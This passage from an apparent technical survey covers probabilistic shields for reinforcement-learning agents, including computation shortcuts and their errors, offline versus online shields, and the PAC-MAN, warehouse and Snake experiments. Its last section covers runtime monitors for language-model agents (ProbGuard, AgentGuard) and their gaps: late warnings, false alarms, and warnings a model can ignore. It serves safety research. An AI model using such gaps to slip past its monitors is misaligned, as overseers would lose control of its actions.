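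Dräger and colleagues solve the problem with mixed-integer linear programming, a method for optimization problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable y(s,a) is 1 if the multi-strategy permits action a in state s and 0 if it blocks it. Another variable, x(s), stands for the highest risk from s under the permitted actions. Written for a limit on risk, the main constraint is

x(s) ≥ Σ P(s,a,s′) · x(s′) − (1 − y(s,a)), summed over s′

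Unsafe states have x = 1, the initial state must have x ≤ ν, and every state must keep at least one action. Blocking an action subtracts 1 from the right-hand side of its constraint, so the constraint no longer has any effect. If the program permits waiting at the junction, the constraint becomes x ≥ 0.01 + 0.99 · x, which only x = 1 satisfies. With ν = 0.1, the program must therefore block waiting.

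The solver finds a series of sound multi-strategies, each more permissive than the last. A builder who runs out of time can stop the solver early and use the latest one.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2016) uses permissive policies. According to Heck and colleagues, these policies give each state a set of permitted probability distributions over actions, as their own memoryless shield does. Permissive synthesis finds these sets by searching for the best score over the whole model, which is NP-hard. The memoryless shield only decides whether to accept the choices an agent has made, one at a time. This takes far less computation and concentrates on behaviour that the agent uses, but an early choice can use up risk that a more valuable later choice would have needed.

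## Computing a shield in advance for a large model

All the shields described so far need the minimal risk of every state the agent may reach. A model checker finds these values quickly for a small map. But the model has to contain every combination of positions, so each extra moving agent multiplies the number of states by more than the number of places on the map. The earlier limit for the turn-based model, V^(m+1) × (m+1) states for V places and m other agents, grows as follows:

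| Other agents | 20 places | 180 places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 64,800 |
| 2 | 24,000 | 17.5 million |
| 3 | 640,000 | 4.2 billion |
| 4 | 16 million | 940 billion |

The last figure is close to the 10^12 states that Jansen and colleagues give for one PAC-MAN maze. That count leaves out the rewards, which would raise it to 10^50.

*Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement* (2025) reports that, on one computer, PRISM's value iteration typically took 46 to 118 seconds and at least 5 gigabytes of memory for models with just over a million states. These runs searched for good policies, not shields, but the calculation is of the same kind. At that rate, a model with 10^12 states would take well over a year and about five million gigabytes.

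Jansen and colleagues therefore never build the whole safety-relevant model. Besides fixing the horizon, they use four shortcuts, of which treating the other agents one at a time saves the most work. However, this shortcut can make the computed risks too low.

### One decision state at a time

With a fixed horizon of k steps, the risk of an action depends only on the states that the agents can reach within those steps. The builder can therefore take one decision state at a time, construct the part of the model within k steps of it, compute the action risks and discard that part. The results are the same as for the whole model. The calculations for different states are independent, so several processors can run them at once.

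This saves memory but usually takes longer, because the parts around neighbouring states overlap and the tool computes the same values repeatedly. In the model with 24,000 states, ten rounds over the whole model take 960,000 multiplications. If the part around each of the 8,000 decision states contained 2,000 states, calculating them separately would take about 640 million. The shortcut is worthwhile when the whole model does not fit in memory or when many processors are available. It helps little with an unlimited horizon, since the part around a state then includes everything reachable from it.

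### Agents outside the horizon

An agent that is too far away to meet the robot within the horizon adds nothing to the risk, so the builder can leave that agent out. On the map with 20 places, leaving out one of three agents reduces the maximum number of states from 640,000 to 24,000. If no agent is close enough to meet the robot, every action has a risk of 0 and the builder can skip the state.

On a large map, this removes most of the computation. In the open grid with 10,000 places, at most 841 forklift positions are close enough to matter over ten moves. If two forklifts are each equally likely to be anywhere, neither is in range in at least about 84% of cases, and both are in range in less than 1%.

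The computed risk stays exact if the distance allows for the robot and the other agent moving towards each other as fast as they can, and if the other agents don't affect one another. In the behaviour models of Jansen and colleagues, an agent's moves depend only on its own place and on the zone the robot is in, so removing a distant agent doesn't change how the others move. In a real warehouse, a distant forklift might block a corridor and make a nearer one turn back towards the robot, so a model of such behaviour has to include both forklifts.

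Leaving out an agent also gives the robot more moves within the same number of transitions. In nine transitions, the robot moves three times if there are two other agents, but four or five times if there is one. If both models use the same step bound, the analysis covers more robot moves in states where an agent is left out, which makes a fixed risk limit stricter in those states. Keeping an empty turn for each missing agent solves the problem.

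### Only the critical states

The builder can also shield only some of the decision states, which reduces the computing time roughly in proportion to the number of states left out. The action risks in the shielded states do not change, but they assume that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards, and nothing stops it from taking the most dangerous action in an unshielded state.

The shielded states also have to come early enough. Suppose a corridor leads to a crossing where, with forklifts on both sides, every move has a risk of 0.3. A shield at the crossing cannot reduce this risk, but a shield at the entrance to the corridor could have kept the robot out.

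Jansen and colleagues tried this shortcut in a simulated warehouse. The learning agent was a forklift that picked up packages from the shelves and took them to the exit, and other forklifts moved through the same narrow corridors. It earned 20 points for loading a package and 20 for delivering it, lost 1 point per time step and received 500 for delivering everything. A collision cost 500 points and ended the episode. The area around the exit was the most crowded, because every forklift had to go there, so the researchers shielded the crossings closest to it. The table shows averages over training:

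| Crossings shielded | Score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 0.16 |
| 2 | −27.6 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 303 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 420 | 0.71 |

Shielding four crossings instead of two raised the win rate by 0.28, while shielding eight instead of four raised it by only 0.12. According to Jansen and colleagues, shielding even more states had very little effect. This suggests that most of the collisions a shield could prevent happened near the exit. Even with eight shielded crossings, however, 29% of episodes ended in a collision. The experiment shows that little protection was lost, but the time saved is unknown because the researchers report no computing times for the warehouse.

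### One other agent at a time

The most drastic shortcut builds a separate model for each of the other agents, containing only that agent and the robot. With 180 places and four other agents, this means four models with 64,800 states each, or 259,200 in total, instead of 940 billion. The builder then combines the separate risks by the inclusion-exclusion principle. For two agents with crash probabilities p and q, the combined risk is

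p + q − p · q

The last term corrects for cases in which both agents would have hit the robot, because the sum counts those cases twice. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the combined risk is 0.28.

Jansen and colleagues justify this step by arguing that a crash with one agent is stochastically independent of a crash with another. In their model, that is true if the robot follows a fixed series of moves, because nothing then connects the other agents' movements. But a shield needs the minimal risk, and the policy that minimizes risk is different in each separate model, while the robot can follow only one policy.

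In a constructed example, the robot is about to enter a corridor. At the far end it will have to dodge left or right to avoid two forklifts:

| | Risk from forklift 1 | Risk from forklift 2 | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge left | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Dodge right | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Separate minima | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the model with forklift 1, the robot dodges left, and in the model with forklift 2, it dodges right, with a risk of 0 in each case. The combined risk computed for entering the corridor is therefore 0, although the true minimum is 0.2. With a limit of λ = 0.05, the shield lets the robot in. At the far end, the shield evaluates each dodge by itself and correctly finds a risk of 0.2 for both, so no action there meets the limit.

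A short derivation, not a published theorem, shows that in this turn-based model the error always goes in the dangerous direction. Let W₁ and W₂ be the highest probabilities of avoiding forklift 1 and forklift 2 separately, and let W be the highest probability of avoiding both. All three cover the same number of robot moves. The claim is that

W ≤ W₁ · W₂

The inequality holds when no steps are left, because both sides are 1 without a crash and 0 after one. It continues to hold as steps are added one at a time. When a forklift makes a random move, only its own factor changes, so taking the average preserves the inequality. When the robot moves, W uses the one move that is best against both forklifts together, while W₁ and W₂ may each use a different move, which can raise the product but never lower it. The combined risk is 1 − W₁ · W₂, so it is never higher than the true risk.

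If the robot's own moves are uncertain, the combined risk can be higher or lower than the true risk. Suppose the robot slips with probability 0.1 into a place where both forklifts are certain to hit it. Each separate risk is 0.1 and the combined risk is 0.19, but the true risk is 0.1.

Könighofer and colleagues write in their 2025 overview that a shield needs upper bounds on the minimal probabilities when the exact values are infeasible to compute. Minimizing the risk separately in each small model gives a lower bound. A builder can get an upper bound from the same models by giving the robot the same fixed series of moves in each. The minimal risk can't be higher than the risk of any plan, so the builder can try several plans and keep the lowest combined result. In the corridor, this gives the correct value of 0.2. Elsewhere the bound may be too high, because a robot that reacts to the forklifts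 can have a lower risk than one that follows a fixed plan.

Another solution is to model agents together whenever more than one is in range. On the large grid with two forklifts, this is the case in less than 1% of the states, so most of the saving remains. This solution helps less at a crowded exit, where the combined danger is greatest.

Some recent methods divide the problem without this error, but they aim to ensure safety with certainty rather than keep risk within a tolerated level. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) study agents that observe only part of the state. They can split a map into regions, such as the four quarters of a grid, and compute a shield for each region in parallel. Each regional model also includes the states just across its border, so that the shield accounts for the risk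 of leaving the region. They report shields for environments a hundred times larger than other model-based methods could handle.

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) covers systems in which the builder controls every agent, such as a line of cars with adaptive cruise control. Each agent gets its own shield, which may rely on guarantees that other agents' shields enforce. This would suit a fleet of warehouse robots but would not help with human-driven forklifts, because no shield enforces a guarantee about them.

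### The PAC-MAN experiment

Jansen and colleagues tested their shields most extensively on PAC-MAN. They computed the risks with Storm over a horizon of ten steps, on a computer with an Intel Core i7-4790K processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. The agent earned 10 points for each dot, lost 1 point per time step, received 500 for clearing the maze and lost 500 if a ghost caught it. It trained for 300 episodes, with the shield loosening whenever the agent stopped making progress. The times are for a single core, and the scores and win rates are averages over training:

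| Maze | Ghosts | Model-checking calls | Time (seconds) | Score without / with shield | Win rate without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 584 | −359.6 / 535.3 | 0.04 / 0.84 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 1,072 | −195.6 / 253.9 | 0.04 / 0.40 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 3,681 | −220.8 / −40.5 | 0.01 / 0.07 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 19,941 | −129.3 / 339.9 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

With one ghost, the shielded agent won about 252 of its 300 training games, compared with about 12 for the unshielded agent. With four ghosts, neither agent won, but the score was 340 with the shield and −129 without it. An agent that gets caught must have collected at least 84 dots to score 340 and at least 38 to score −129, so the shield evidently kept the agent alive for longer.

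Jansen and colleagues attribute the poor win rates with three or four ghosts to the ten-step horizon, which they say was too short to keep the ghosts from surrounding PAC-MAN. This is plausible, especially if a step means one move by one agent. The paper doesn't say whether it does, but if so, ten steps with four ghosts in the same model would include only two further moves by PAC-MAN.

Treating the ghosts separately may also have contributed. Like the robot between the two forklifts, a surrounded PAC-MAN could escape from each ghost alone but not from all of them together. A longer horizon would not correct that error. The paper describes this shortcut but does not say exactly which mazes it was used for. The number of calls suggests that the largest maze depended on it. A maze with 180 places and four ghosts has almost 200 billion decision states, far too many for 269,426 calls unless the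 calculation drops or separates most of the ghosts.

Jansen and colleagues mention models of roughly a million states, but the calls took only 0.07 to 0.18 seconds on average, so most were probably for much smaller models. Four cores would reduce the time for the largest maze to about 83 minutes.

Dividing the computation into thousands of calls was probably unnecessary for the smallest maze. A 9 × 7 maze has at most 63 places, so by the formula above the whole model with one ghost has at most 63² × 2 = 7,938 states. A single run of the recursion over them should take a fraction of a second, compared with 584 seconds for the separate calls. A builder should therefore estimate the size of the whole model before using any of the shortcuts.

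Four mazes and one warehouse are too few to predict how well a shield will work elsewhere, and Jansen and colleagues report no spread between repeated training runs. The learning agents were also very simple. In PAC-MAN, the agent's decisions depended on three features: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision with a ghost was imminent and whether a ghost was one step away. The forklift agent used five similar features. A more capable agent might learn to avoid many of these collisions without a shield, so adding one would improve its results less.

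The test conditions also favoured the behaviour models. The researchers learned how ghosts and forklifts move from small versions of the same simulated worlds, so the shield later faced the same kind of agent that had produced the training data. The results do not show how a shield would perform among human drivers, who may behave differently in a larger or busier warehouse.

Jansen and colleagues also did not compare their results with risks from an undivided model. The maze with two ghosts would have been suitable because it has at most 102 places, so the whole model has no more than 3.2 million states. A comparison there would have shown how often treating the ghosts separately changes which actions the shield allows.

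### More recent computing times

Few papers on shields report how long the risks took to compute. Rieder and colleagues report these times for shields with an unlimited horizon, computed with TEMPEST on a laptop with an Intel Core i7-11800H processor and 32 gigabytes of memory. On the simulated highway, the shield keeps a car at least 20 metres from other vehicles. On the frozen lake, a robot may slip into holes. The times for the lake are averages over ten random maps of each size.

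| Environment | Size | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, two lanes, fixed speed | 358 table entries | 0.1 |
| Highway, two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 table entries | 0.7 |
| Highway, three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 table entries | Under 2.7 |
| Highway, three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 table entries | 50 |
| Taxiing aircraft | About 1,100 table entries | 0.19 |
| Frozen lake, 5 × 5 | 25 tiles | 0.15 |
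| Frozen lake, 50 × 50 | 2,500 tiles | 15.4 |

The time depends on more than the number of states. The largest frozen lake has only 2,500 positions but took almost a third as long as the largest highway model. A recursion over so few states is fast, so the tool probably spent much of that time on other work, such as building the model. For comparison, Heck and colleagues computed the minimal risks for about 87,000 states in less than a second.

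These times are short enough to recompute a shield whenever the model changes, but all of these models are much smaller than the one for the largest PAC-MAN maze. Könighofer and colleagues state in their overview that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, citing the PAC-MAN work. Those billions of states are in the full model, which the shortcuts avoid building, so the figure does not mean that a tool can compute exact risks for that many states at once. They also list computational effort among the drawbacks of shields and warn that real applications may need far larger models.

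Symbolic model checking is one way to handle larger models, because it represents sets of states with compact formulas or diagrams instead of listing each state. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add it to TempestPy. It works best when many states share a regular structure.

A large shield also has to be stored. Rieder and colleagues convert their tables into decision trees, which find the allowed actions through a series of simple tests, such as whether the car ahead is within a certain distance. For the largest highway model, a 555-node tree replaces a table of 232,216 entries. However, the tree stores only the allowed actions, not the risks, so a builder who wants to try another threshold has to keep the original risks and generate a new tree.

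Many entries in such a table may never be used. Rieder and colleagues point out that a trained agent rarely operates over the entire state space. This is a reason to consider computing risks while the agent runs, and only for the states it is about to reach.

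## Computing a shield while the agent runs

In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) proposed computing the risks of an agent's next decision while it has nothing to decide, such as when a robot is driving from one end of a corridor to the other. They argued that computing every risk in advance takes too long for large environments and fills too much memory, and that searching a huge table can slow the agent down. In their example, a service robot inspects the machines in a factory while transporters carry parts through corridors that may be too narrow for two.

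This is what "online shield" usually means, as opposed to a shield updated by episode. In TempestPy, Pranger and Könighofer use "online" in a third sense, for the phase when the agent trains under the shield, although the library computes all the risks beforehand.

### From one decision to the next

Suppose the robot has just chosen a task, such as driving through a corridor, that takes four moves. In the extended 2022 version, Könighofer and colleagues count time in turns, and every agent moves once per turn. The robot's position after four turns is certain, but a nearby forklift may have taken any of several routes by then. The shield therefore first lists every situation the robot could find on arrival, with its probability according to the forklift's behaviour model.

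From each of these situations, the shield extends the model by h further turns. The forklift keeps choosing tasks at random, and the robot may choose any available task. The resulting small MDP covers the current corridor and the h turns after it, so the horizon starts when the robot arrives.

The shield then evaluates each task that the robot could choose next. It fixes that task in every arrival situation and assumes the safest possible choices afterwards. The risk of task t is

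R(t) = c + Σ Pr(s) · Q_h(s,t), summed over the arrival situations s

where c is the probability of a collision before the robot arrives, Pr(s) is the probability of arriving in situation s, and Q_h(s,t) is the risk of the task over the h turns that follow. The shield applies the relative rule to these values, or an absolute limit with the safest task as a fallback. Since the tasks don't depend on one another, several processor cores can evaluate them at the same time.

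This small MDP has no cycles, because each state includes the number of turns since the robot set out. If all the agents return to their old places after six turns, the result is a new state. A program can start with the states at the horizon, where the risk is 1 after a collision and 0 otherwise, and work backwards to the present. It handles each state once, because it has already computed the risks of all that state's successors. Unlike value iteration over an unlimited run, it needs no test for when to stop.

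While the robot is on its way, the forklift may reach a crossing and turn. Könighofer and colleagues then update the shield, if there is time, by restarting the analysis from the current state. That state is already in the model and the model's transitions haven't changed, so the program can reuse most of the earlier results. A task whose risk was exactly 0 before the update still has a risk of 0, because an average of risks can be 0 only if every possible situation has a risk of 0.

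### When the average hides the danger

Before any update, R(t) is an average over situations that may differ greatly. In a constructed example, the robot will be able to turn left or right at the end of its corridor. A forklift will enter the left corridor with probability 0.1 and otherwise drive away:

| Next task | Forklift drives away (0.9) | Forklift enters on the left (0.1) | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
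| Turn left | 0 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Turn right | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With an absolute limit of 0.05, the shield allows both tasks, so the robot may turn left even when the forklift is coming towards it. A stricter shield with δ = 1 is worse because it allows only the task with the lowest average risk. The robot then has to turn left in both situations, with a risk of 0.4 when the forklift approaches, although turning right would have a risk of 0.05. If the shield evaluated each situation separately, the robot could turn left when the forklift drives away and right when it approaches. Its overall risk would be 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, an eighth of the 0.04 under the stricter shield.

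An update solves the problem if the forklift turns early enough. Once it enters the left corridor, the risks become 0.4 and 0.05, and the shield blocks the left turn under either rule. But if the forklift turns just before the robot arrives, there may be no time for an update.

A safer design stores the risks for every arrival situation and looks up the right ones when the agent arrives. This requires hardly any extra computation, because the backward calculation already produces each Q_h(s,t) before averaging. The abstract of the 2022 paper describes a shield like this, but the paper's formal definition gives one list of allowed tasks for all arrival situations.

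The term c also raises the computed risk of every task, even though a collision on the way is no longer possible once the robot has arrived safely. Suppose two tasks have risks of 0.01 and 0.1 after arrival. With δ = 0.5, the shield blocks the riskier one, because half of 0.1 is more than 0.01. If the robot also has a 10% chance of colliding in the corridor, the computed risks become 0.109 and 0.19. Half of 0.19 is 0.095, which is less than 0.109, so the shield allows both. Looking up the risks on arrival avoids this error too, because those risks no longer include c.

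### The time available for the analysis

The analysis has to finish before the robot reaches its next decision. Könighofer and colleagues give no upper limit on how long it can take, so a robot may arrive before its shield is ready. They therefore restrict the method to settings where the agent can wait or do something else until the analysis finishes. They also recommend that the average time between decisions be longer than the average analysis time.

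Comparing averages is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose that every corridor takes one second to travel, 95% of analyses take half a second, and the rest take five seconds. The average analysis takes only 0.725 seconds, but the shield is late at one decision in twenty. A builder should therefore compare the slowest analyses with the shortest corridors. These often occur together, because closely spaced crossings give the robot less time between decisions and add decisions to the model.

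The robot must also be safe while it waits. If the analysis at the junction finishes ten steps late, the robot has a 9.6% probability of crashing before it can choose, almost twice the risk of taking the road. The other agents also keep moving, so a result computed for the moment the robot arrives may be out of date by the time it is ready. The model can allow for this by including a few turns of waiting at the end of the corridor.

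### How long the analysis took in Snake

Könighofer and colleagues tested the method on their two-player version of Snake. The game has six maps made of corridors and crossings, and a snake chooses a new direction only at a crossing. A player can win by finishing its apples first or by cutting off the other snake. If the two heads collide, the game is a tie. The shield had to keep its snake's head away from the other snake and from its own body.

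Each state of the model includes the positions of both snakes' heads and tails and the crossings that their bodies cover, which together determine the occupied corridors. Whenever the shielded snake entered a corridor, the program built the model for the next crossing and Storm computed the risks. The screen coloured the corridors by risk, from green for low to red for high.

The researchers measured 200 such computations on one map, with snakes of length 10 and 15 and horizons from 10 to 29. They used a computer with an Intel Core i7-4700MQ processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. The times include building the model:

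| Horizon (turns after arrival) | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 17 | Under 1 second | Under 1 second |
| 20 | Under 1 second | About 3 seconds |
| Close to 30 | More than 10 seconds | In the range of minutes |

If every corridor takes at least one second, the analysis for a horizon of 17 finishes in time in every measured case. But 200 measurements cannot rule out rare delays. If 1% of all analyses took too long, a sample of 200 would include none of them about 13% of the time.

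The experiments didn't vary the number of decisions ahead separately from the horizon. It appears in an upper limit on the number of states, which is proportional to

h · l^(n_a) · l^(n_e)

where l is the length of the snakes, and n_a and n_e are the numbers of decisions that the shielded snake and its opponent can reach within the horizon. Each further opponent adds another factor of this kind. With three decisions each, lengthening the snakes from 10 to 15 would raise the limit by a factor of 1.5⁶, or about 11. In the measurements, however, the longer snakes increased the computing time only slightly. The limit is therefore far too pessimistic about length, probably because a snake can be bent only in ways that match its recent route.

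Könighofer and colleagues compare these times with the roughly six hours it took to compute the offline shield for the largest PAC-MAN maze with a horizon of ten. Those six hours covered every situation in that game, whereas a second is the time needed for a single decision in a different game with fewer opponents.

### What to do when the shield is late

If the robot waits for its shield, it pauses at crossings when the analysis is late. If the software instead allows every action until the result arrives, the robot doesn't pause, and the only sign of a late analysis may be an unexplained collision. A simulator that stops its clock during the analysis hides the delay until the robot runs in real time. The builder should therefore log when each analysis finishes and when the robot needs the result.

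Shortening the horizon saves the most time. In Snake, the longest computing time at least tripled between horizons 17 and 20, or by a factor of about 1.4 per turn. At this rate, reducing the horizon from 20 to 15 would make the analysis about five times faster. The horizon should still reach past the next decision, for the reasons given earlier.

The builder can also leave out agents that are too far away to meet the robot, which doesn't change the risks. Analysing nearby agents one at a time saves more work but can make the computed risks too low. Combining several corridors into one longer task reduces the number of decisions. This shrinks the model and gives the shield more time for each analysis, but the robot can't change direction until the task ends.

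A program can also compute a result for a short horizon first and then for longer ones, so that a result is ready sooner. If each extra turn in the horizon multiplies the computation time by 1.4, computing horizons of 10, 15 and 20 one after another takes about 22% longer than computing 20 alone. The robot uses the longest-horizon result that has finished, and waits only if there is none.

These measures make it harder for the agent to learn under the shield. In their 2025 overview, Könighofer and colleagues note that learning algorithms that converge in an MDP also converge under a shield, provided its restrictions stay fixed. An online shield may break this condition, because the tasks it allows at a crossing can depend on where the robot came from, whether an update finished and how busy the processor was. Storing the risks of each arrival situation and using one fixed horizon removes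 most of this variation.

### Choosing between offline and online shields

| | Offline shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Computes the risks of all decision states; published times range from a fraction of a second to several hours | Needs the map and the behaviour models, but no risks |
| Memory | One number for each action in each decision state | The small model for the next decision |
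| Delay at a decision | One table lookup | None if the analysis finishes in time; otherwise the agent has to wait |
| Changing environment | Someone has to recompute the affected part of the table | The next analysis uses the new map or behaviour model |
| Testing before use | A model checker can find the worst total risk of the finished shield, if the whole model fits in memory | The builder can test only a sample of the situations |

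An online shield doesn't detect changes by itself. If a pallet blocks a corridor, something has to remove that corridor from the map before the next analysis can account for the blockage. If drivers start to behave differently, the shield keeps using the old probabilities until someone updates the behaviour model.

An offline shield is the better choice when the environment seldom changes and the model is small enough to solve whole. The lookup delay described as a drawback in the 2020 paper is negligible when the table fits in memory. But for horizons close to 30, Könighofer and colleagues estimate that an offline shield for Snake would take days to compute and need a large table. At ten seconds each, 8,640 decision states take a full day on one core.

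During long training, an online shield can still need more total computing time than a table computed in advance, because it analyses the same situations repeatedly. If an agent makes 270,000 decisions and each analysis takes half a second, the analyses take 37.5 hours. Computing a table for 10,000 decision states at the same speed takes 83 minutes. The builder can combine the two methods by storing each online result and reusing it when the situation recurs. The table then contains only states the agent has visited, but the builder has to clear it whenever the model changes.

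### Removing the shield after training

The Snake experiments suggest that it is a mistake to use a shield only during training, even though both offline and online shields use computing resources for as long as they run.

The simplest agent used tabular Q-learning, which learns to estimate the reward that follows from each action. It observed only the distance to the next apple. It earned 10 points for each apple and 50 for eating all its apples first, and it lost 100 points if it lost the game. With a horizon of 15, the shielded agent earned high rewards from the start of training. In 100 games after training, with the shield still in place, it won 96, while the agent trained without a shield won 54. The paper doesn't make clear whether the second agent had a shield in those games, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from training with a shield and how much from playing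 with one.

Könighofer and colleagues then trained neural networks with deep Q-learning for 270,000 steps and tested them with and without a shield. A cautious agent earned most of its reward from apples and nothing for cutting off its opponent. A reckless agent earned 10 points for an apple and 100 for any win, which gave it an incentive to approach the other snake. Both agents earned more during training with a shield than without one.

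Every 10,000 training steps, the researchers had the current policy play 1,000 games without a shield. In most of the experiments, the order reversed in these games, and agents that had trained under a shield collided more often than those that had trained without one. The table shows the final results for the reckless agent, again over 1,000 games each, with average rewards in brackets. The shield used during play had an absolute limit of 0.01.

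| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 (78.13) | 913 (95.97) |
| Shield with a limit of 0.01 | 698 (39.06) | 906 (93.26) |
| Same, with penalties for blocked actions | 776 (60.28) | 919 (97.50) |
| Limit of 0.5, with penalties | 741 (45.05) | 925 (96.89) |

With the shield on, all four agents performed about equally well, and none lost a game through a collision. With the shield off, the agent trained without one won 172 more games than the agent trained under the ordinary shield. Its lead over the other three is far too large to be due to chance in the games played, but some of the differences among those three could be. The table gives only one policy for each kind of training, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

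Such a failure can arise in the junction model. Suppose the robot loses one point for a crash and gets none for reaching the goal, and its estimate for every action starts at 0. A shield blocks the aisle throughout training. The robot learns that the road is worth −0.05 on average and that waiting also has a negative value, but its estimate for the aisle stays at 0 because it never tries it. Once the builder removes the shield, the robot chooses the aisle because it has the highest estimate, and crashes in 30% of runs.

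The penalties were meant to prevent this. Könighofer and colleagues call a shield with penalties an informed shield. For each action the shield blocked, the agent received −100, as if it had tried that action and lost. At the junction, such a penalty would lower the estimate for the aisle and solve the problem, but in Snake the penalties recovered 78 of the 172 lost wins.

Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties came too early to be clear. A shielded agent received a penalty for a move that might lead to a collision several moves later, whereas an unshielded agent received it for the move that ended in the collision. Another likely reason is that a shielded agent seldom enters dangerous situations, so it gets little practice escaping them. The 2025 overview similarly notes that exploring unsafe states can help an agent understand its task, and that a strict shield may prevent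 this.

The penalty of −100 is also the same whether an action's risk is 2% or 90%. A penalty proportional to the risk would give the agent more information, but the Snake experiments did not test this. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training to guarantee safety.

### Runtime monitors for language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have applied probabilistic model checking to agents in which a large language model chooses the actions, such as household robots that follow spoken requests. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first titled *Pro2Guard* (2025), describes the system with the most detailed measurements.

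ProbGuard records what the agent does and describes each moment by a few true-or-false statements, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". It counts how often one combination of truth values follows another and turns the counts into probabilities, which gives a Markov chain, which is like an MDP without choices. PRISM then computes the probability that a run from the current state will stay safe. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its instructions and asks it to reconsider.

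ProbGuard computes this probability by assuming that the agent will behave as it usually does, whereas a shield computes risk by assuming the safest later behaviour. If the robot at the junction waits with probability 0.99 and otherwise takes the road, its Markov chain gives a total risk of 0.523, while the minimal risk is 0.05. With θ = 0.9, ProbGuard would intervene at once, but a shield with λ = 0.06 would let the robot keep waiting. ProbGuard therefore detects risk that builds up as the agent repeats its usual behaviour. But it doesn't show which action would be safer, and its prediction no longer applies once the agent changes its behaviour in response to a warning.

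Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. They recorded 30 runs of each task to build that task's Markov chain.

| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
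| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at θ = 0.9 prevented most unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. Warning the agent at the same threshold was safer and more productive than stopping it at θ = 0.5. However, a warning provides no guarantee, because the language model can ignore it.

In a driving simulator, ProbGuard monitored Apollo, an automated driving system that doesn't use a language model. With θ = 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before a violation, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe test run. With θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms, and warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before a violation, with less than a second's notice in three of the seven scenarios. Each check took about 0.1 seconds on average, and Wang and colleagues suggest running one every half second to a second, so the shortest warnings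 would come too late to help.

It made sense to stop computing online in the household system because its Markov chains had at most a few dozen states and didn't change while the agent ran. Calling PRISM at every decision took 430 milliseconds on average, so Wang and colleagues computed the probability for every state beforehand and stored the results. This reduced the delay to less than 50 milliseconds with 32 states and to 5–8 milliseconds for the smallest models. The faster version still monitors the agent at runtime, but it looks up probabilities in a table, as an offline shield does.

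The small number of recorded runs weakens the guarantee. Wang and colleagues calculate that bounding the error of the computed probability by 0.1 with 95% confidence would require at least 185 runs for driving and 530 for household tasks, and far more in some cases. With 30 runs, the measured results are the only evidence that the probabilities are useful. The guarantee also wouldn't cover errors caused by omitting an important fact from the true-or-false statements.

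*AgentGuard* (2025) describes a framework that does change its model while the agent runs. It observes the agent's inputs and outputs, translates them into events and uses these to build and update an MDP, which it analyses by probabilistic model checking. The framework has to repeat the analysis as the model changes, because a table computed once would soon be out of date. This is closer to an online shield than ProbGuard is, but the MDP describes the agent's observed behaviour, so there is no data on actions the agent has never taken.

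In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute risk bounds at runtime without an MDP. They write security policies in Datalog, a logical language, and allow for checks that sometimes fail, such as a detector for personal data. Suppose private information leaks only if two detectors both miss it, and each misses it with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the risk is 0.01, but if both detectors fail on the same inputs, it is 0.1. Their method gives an upper bound on the risk that holds however the failures are correlated. On standard benchmarks for agents that use a terminal or other software tools, they report a better balance between security and usefulness than earlier methods.
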